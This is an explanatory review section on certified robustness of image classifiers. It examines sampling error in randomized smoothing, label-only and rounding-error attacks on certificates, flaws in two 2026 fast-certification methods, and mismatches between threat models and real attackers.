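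A smoothing certificate covers the true majority vote, but a system certified with 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies may use only 100 for everyday predictions. Suppose an attack just inside the certified radius leaves the right class with 51% of the true vote. A plain majority of 100 votes is then wrong about 38% of the time, while a majority of 100,000 is practically never wrong. Cohen and colleagues' prediction rule avoids most of these errors by abstaining when the vote is close.

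The smoothing theorem also gives a correction to the certified radius for systems that don't abstain. At 0.4σ inside the radius, the right class has at least 65.5% of the true vote, so it fails to win a majority of 100 votes only about once in a thousand tries. With σ = 0.5, a certified radius of 0.64 therefore shrinks to about 0.44 for a system that counts 100 votes. The correction would have to be larger if an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly, because each submission is another chance of an error.

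In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) show how much repeated attempts can matter. They attacked a smoothed classifier of handwritten zeros and ones, trying 1,000 slightly different changes to each image. The permitted failure rate was 0.1%. At a very high noise level (σ = 7), they broke 21% of the certificates when the system used 100 votes and 4.8% when it used 10,000. At σ = 1, they broke 0.24% and 0.05%.

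The attack was designed to exploit rounding errors, and the role of sampling error was not studied. Sampling error is the more likely cause, because the effect of rounding would hardly depend on the number of votes. If the right class has 60% of the true vote, it gets fewer than 50 of 100 votes about 1.7% of the time, so 1,000 tries would produce about 17 wrong answers.

Using fewer votes can help against attackers who see only the returned label. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, ran three such attacks on a smoothed ResNet-50, using 200 ImageNet images and up to 2,000 queries per image. The successful changes to the images were at least 30 times as long as the certified radii, and they were longer when the system used fewer votes. All three attacks use a binary search to find the point where the label changes. With few votes, the label near that point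 varies from one query to the next, so the search stops in the wrong place. RayS, the attack that depends least on this search, was affected least.

More noise gave larger certificates but little extra protection against these attacks. A ResNet-50 trained on noisy images and smoothed at σ = 0.25 had the same accuracy and resistance as the ordinary ResNet-50 smoothed at σ = 0.15. Against RayS, it did worse than the ordinary ResNet-50 without smoothing.

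Maho and colleagues conclude that a little noise and a few votes are enough for a practical defence. That conclusion applies only to attackers who don't have the model. Someone with a copy can average as many noisy versions as they like and find the boundary precisely. The factor of 30 is an upper limit on how loose the certificates are, since a stronger attack might succeed with a smaller change.

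This check matters most for smoothed systems, including most wrapped classifiers. A network from certified training or with a Lipschitz architecture normally runs exactly as certified. The exception is when a developer verifies the network and then converts its weights to a coarser number format to save memory. The converted network is a different function and needs its own certificate.

### Does the proof cover the computation?

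Two methods from 2026 estimate the vote share quickly instead of collecting thousands of votes, then put the estimate into the usual formula for the radius. The formula is valid only if the estimate is a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's true vote share.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* aims to certify existing classifiers without training them on noise:

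1. Run the network once on the clean image, and compute how its internal features respond to a tiny change in each pixel.
2. Assume that the features respond at the same rate to large changes. This is called linearization. Treat the class scores under noise as Gaussian, with a mean and spread given by a formula that also allows for uncertainty in the last layer's weights.
3. Replace this Gaussian with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of class probabilities.
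4. Draw 100,000 lists from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often class A has the highest probability, and compute a lower confidence bound from the count.
5. Use this bound as pA in the formula σΦ⁻¹(pA).

The paper's theorem covers only step 3. It bounds the difference between the Gaussian and Dirichlet versions when the scores vary little under noise. The proof has a gap, because it assumes a Dirichlet distribution with a chosen mean and covariance. Once the mean is fixed, a Dirichlet distribution has only one parameter left, so it generally can't match the covariance too.

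No theorem limits the error from linearization, and the method doesn't subtract either error from the vote share. The confidence bound in step 4 covers only random variation in the draws from the fitted distribution, so more draws make the estimate more precise, but it may still be wrong.

Linearization is reasonable for small changes to the input, but smoothing noise is large. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a typical noise pattern has an l2 length of 0.5 × √3,072, or about 28. An ordinary network's prediction can change many times over that distance, regardless of its slope at the original input.

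In the paper's own comparison, ordinary sampling at σ = 0.5 gives a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise a certified accuracy of 8.4% at radius zero and 0% at radius 1.0. The reported figures for the new method are 85.4% and 75.2%. Ordinary sampling with 100,000 votes measures the vote share to within about half a percentage point, so the smoothed network does fail on roughly nine images in ten. On about 77% of the images, the new method has apparently certified a majority that doesn't exist.

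On a Raspberry Pi 4, the time per image for one small network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4 seconds, but the radius from the faster method is an estimate without a guarantee. A user can detect errors in the estimate by also certifying a few dozen test images with ordinary sampling and comparing the radii.

Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, do prove something about the real smoothed classifier. They train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares in a single run:

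1. Classify up to 10,000 noisy copies of every training image and record the vote shares.
2. Start from a copy of the base classifier and retrain its last layer to predict these shares from the clean image.
3. On images held out from training, take real votes and measure how far the surrogate overestimates the share of its chosen class. Choose an offset δ large enough to cover the overestimate on all but a permitted fraction of images.
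4. For a new image, subtract δ from the surrogate's predicted share q and compute the radius σΦ⁻¹(q − δ).

For example, if q is 0.95, δ is 0.16 and σ is 0.10, subtracting δ from q reduces the radius from 0.16 to 0.08. The proof applies to new images from the same source as the held-out ones. For such an image, q − δ is a lower bound on the top class's vote share with at least the chosen probability. If the bound holds and is above one half, the surrogate gives the same answer as the smoothed classifier for that image, and the smoothed classifier keeps this answer throughout the radius.

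However, the proof guarantees agreement between the surrogate and the smoothed classifier only on the original image. The surrogate is an ordinary network that runs once without noise, so a small change to the image may change its answer but not the smoothed classifier's. If the deployed system returns the surrogate's answers, the certificate does not cover them, because it applies only to the smoothed classifier.

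The failure chance here is also an average over randomly drawn images, so it can be higher for an image that an attacker chooses. In ordinary smoothing, it applies separately to every image, including one an attacker has chosen. A change in the kind of images the system receives can also invalidate the offset.

Park and colleagues permit a failure rate of 25% in their main results, for both the surrogate and ordinary sampling. At that rate, the surrogate's certified accuracy at radius zero is within 0.84 percentage points of sampling's. The next table shows how the offset changes at a stricter rate. Setting q = 1 in the formula gives the largest possible radius.

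| Test set | σ | Offset at 25% | Largest possible radius | Offset at 1% | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) | 0.25 | 0.00 | no limit | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.76 | none |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.66 | none |

No image can get a certificate when the offset is above 0.5, so certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet must be zero at a failure rate of 1%. The paper instead lists 33.9% and 27.4%, the same as at a failure rate of 25%. The surrogate could still be useful for choosing which images to certify with real votes. Preparing it takes about as much computation as certifying 50,000 to 100,000 images by ordinary sampling.

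Shortcuts like these mainly affect smoothed systems. They are most tempting for the owner of an existing classifier, who wants to avoid both retraining and sampling. A purpose-built network fails the same check if its Lipschitz constant was estimated by searching for steep spots instead of taken from a proven bound.

### Is the arithmetic sound?

Computers round most numbers to a fixed number of binary digits, but the proofs assume exact arithmetic. If rounding makes the computed radius slightly too large, an attack may exist just inside it. Jin and colleagues look for such attacks by moving the image towards the decision boundary by exactly the computed radius. They then try thousands of neighbouring values, each differing only in the last digits, until one changes the classifier's answer.

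On linear classifiers with random weights, the attack succeeded about half the time when the length of the change was itself a rounded number. Rounding makes the radius too large, instead of too small, roughly that often. When the length was replaced by a guaranteed upper limit on it, the success rate was about 5%. On linear classifiers trained to tell two handwritten digits apart, the highest success rates were 23% with the rounded length and 0.16% with the upper limit.

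They also tested two verifiers on small networks. They found a change that flipped the network's answer, then used the verifier to check whether any change of that length could flip it. Beta-CROWN, part of the alpha-beta-CROWN verifier, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images. A verifier based on an exact optimization program wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images on an ordinarily trained network.

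Most of these errors are far too small to matter by themselves. For one image, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the successful attack had a length of 333.6087764918924, but nobody knows a real attacker's budget that precisely. Still, the results show that a "proved" answer from such software is not a mathematical proof. The error reached about 1,000 in a linear classifier with huge inputs and tiny weights, so a fixed safety margin can't cover every case. Jin and colleagues could also construct a classifier that was open to attack even 0.1 inside its computed radius, which matters if the model comes from someone who might have designed it to deceive the verifier.

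The remedy is rounded interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower limit, rounded down, and an upper limit, rounded up. With three decimal places, one third becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. The lower limit of the final radius is then safe to report. The attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded against radii computed this way. Jin and colleagues prove that the method works for any certificate built from operations that have rounded interval versions, but they demonstrate it only on linear classifiers. For a deep network, the margin must also exceed the rounding error in the deployed network's classification of the attacked image.

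Rounding matters more for purpose-built networks, since a guarantee with no chance of failure is a main reason to choose them. Coarser number formats make the errors larger. Near 10, neighbouring numbers in the standard 16-bit format are about 0.008 apart. A Lipschitz network that computes its scores in this format could overstate a margin by that much from the final rounding alone, and errors from earlier layers would add to it. Smoothing counts votes exactly, in whole numbers, but the program still rounds the noise and the final radius.

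### Does the threat model match the attacker?

A sound certificate is little help if the attacker can make changes it doesn't cover. Shifting a picture of narrow black and white stripes sideways by one pixel barely changes how it looks, but can completely change every pixel. On a CIFAR-10 image, that is an l2 distance of about 55, far beyond any certified radius. Cullen and colleagues cite this mismatch in arguing that certified robustness does not yet imply security. They add that many certified radii are so small that an attacker can exceed them with a change nobody would notice.

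Their central argument is that an image an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate. They expect attacked images to have smaller radii on average, because they tend to lie close to a boundary, but nobody has proved this. They consider the absence of a certificate the only reliable and useful signal.

They also argue that certificates can help attackers. Someone who learns that an image has a certified radius of 0.5 can skip every smaller change and start searching at that size. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

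Defenders of certification have a good reply to the central argument if the attacker's limit is known. Suppose a system acts only on images with a certified radius of at least 0.5, and the attacker can make only changes shorter than 0.5. If the altered image gets such a certificate, the original lies within its radius, so the classifier gives both images the same answer. The attacker can make the system refuse an image but can't make it act on a different answer. Some Lipschitz classifiers build in this rule by abstaining in a strip between the classes, so they never assign two nearby inputs to different classes.

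Cullen and colleagues accept that an answer stays the same when the attacker obeys the limit, but object that the answer may be wrong. This is true of any classifier that makes mistakes without an attack. Certified accuracy accounts for such mistakes on labelled test images, but it can't show which answers on new images are wrong.

Carlini and colleagues' system certified 71.1% of ImageNet images correctly at radius 0.5, so under this rule it could refuse up to 28.9% of unattacked images. The owner needs a person or a second system to handle the refused images, and an attacker who only wants to cause delay can trigger more refusals. A published accuracy figure that leaves out refusals would not show this extra work.

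Disclosing a certificate does not weaken the guarantee, which holds whatever the attacker learns. Under the usual threat model, the attacker already knows the full model and can compute its certificates. Still, a service that customers can only query need not return the certified radius with every answer, and withholding it makes attacks beyond that radius harder to find.

Cullen and colleagues also consider the objection that a limited guarantee is better than none. They answer that the word "guarantee" may lead owners to neglect other protections. This prediction about people's behavior doesn't weaken the proofs, but it is a reason to publish the norm, the radius and the refusal rate with every certificate.

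Existing and purpose-built classifiers can both be certified against the wrong threat model, but this is usually easier to correct for an existing one. Its owner can change the noise or switch to masking without replacing the classifier, although either may work poorly without fine-tuning. The developer of a purpose-built network trained for l-infinity attacks would probably have to train a new one for l2 attacks.
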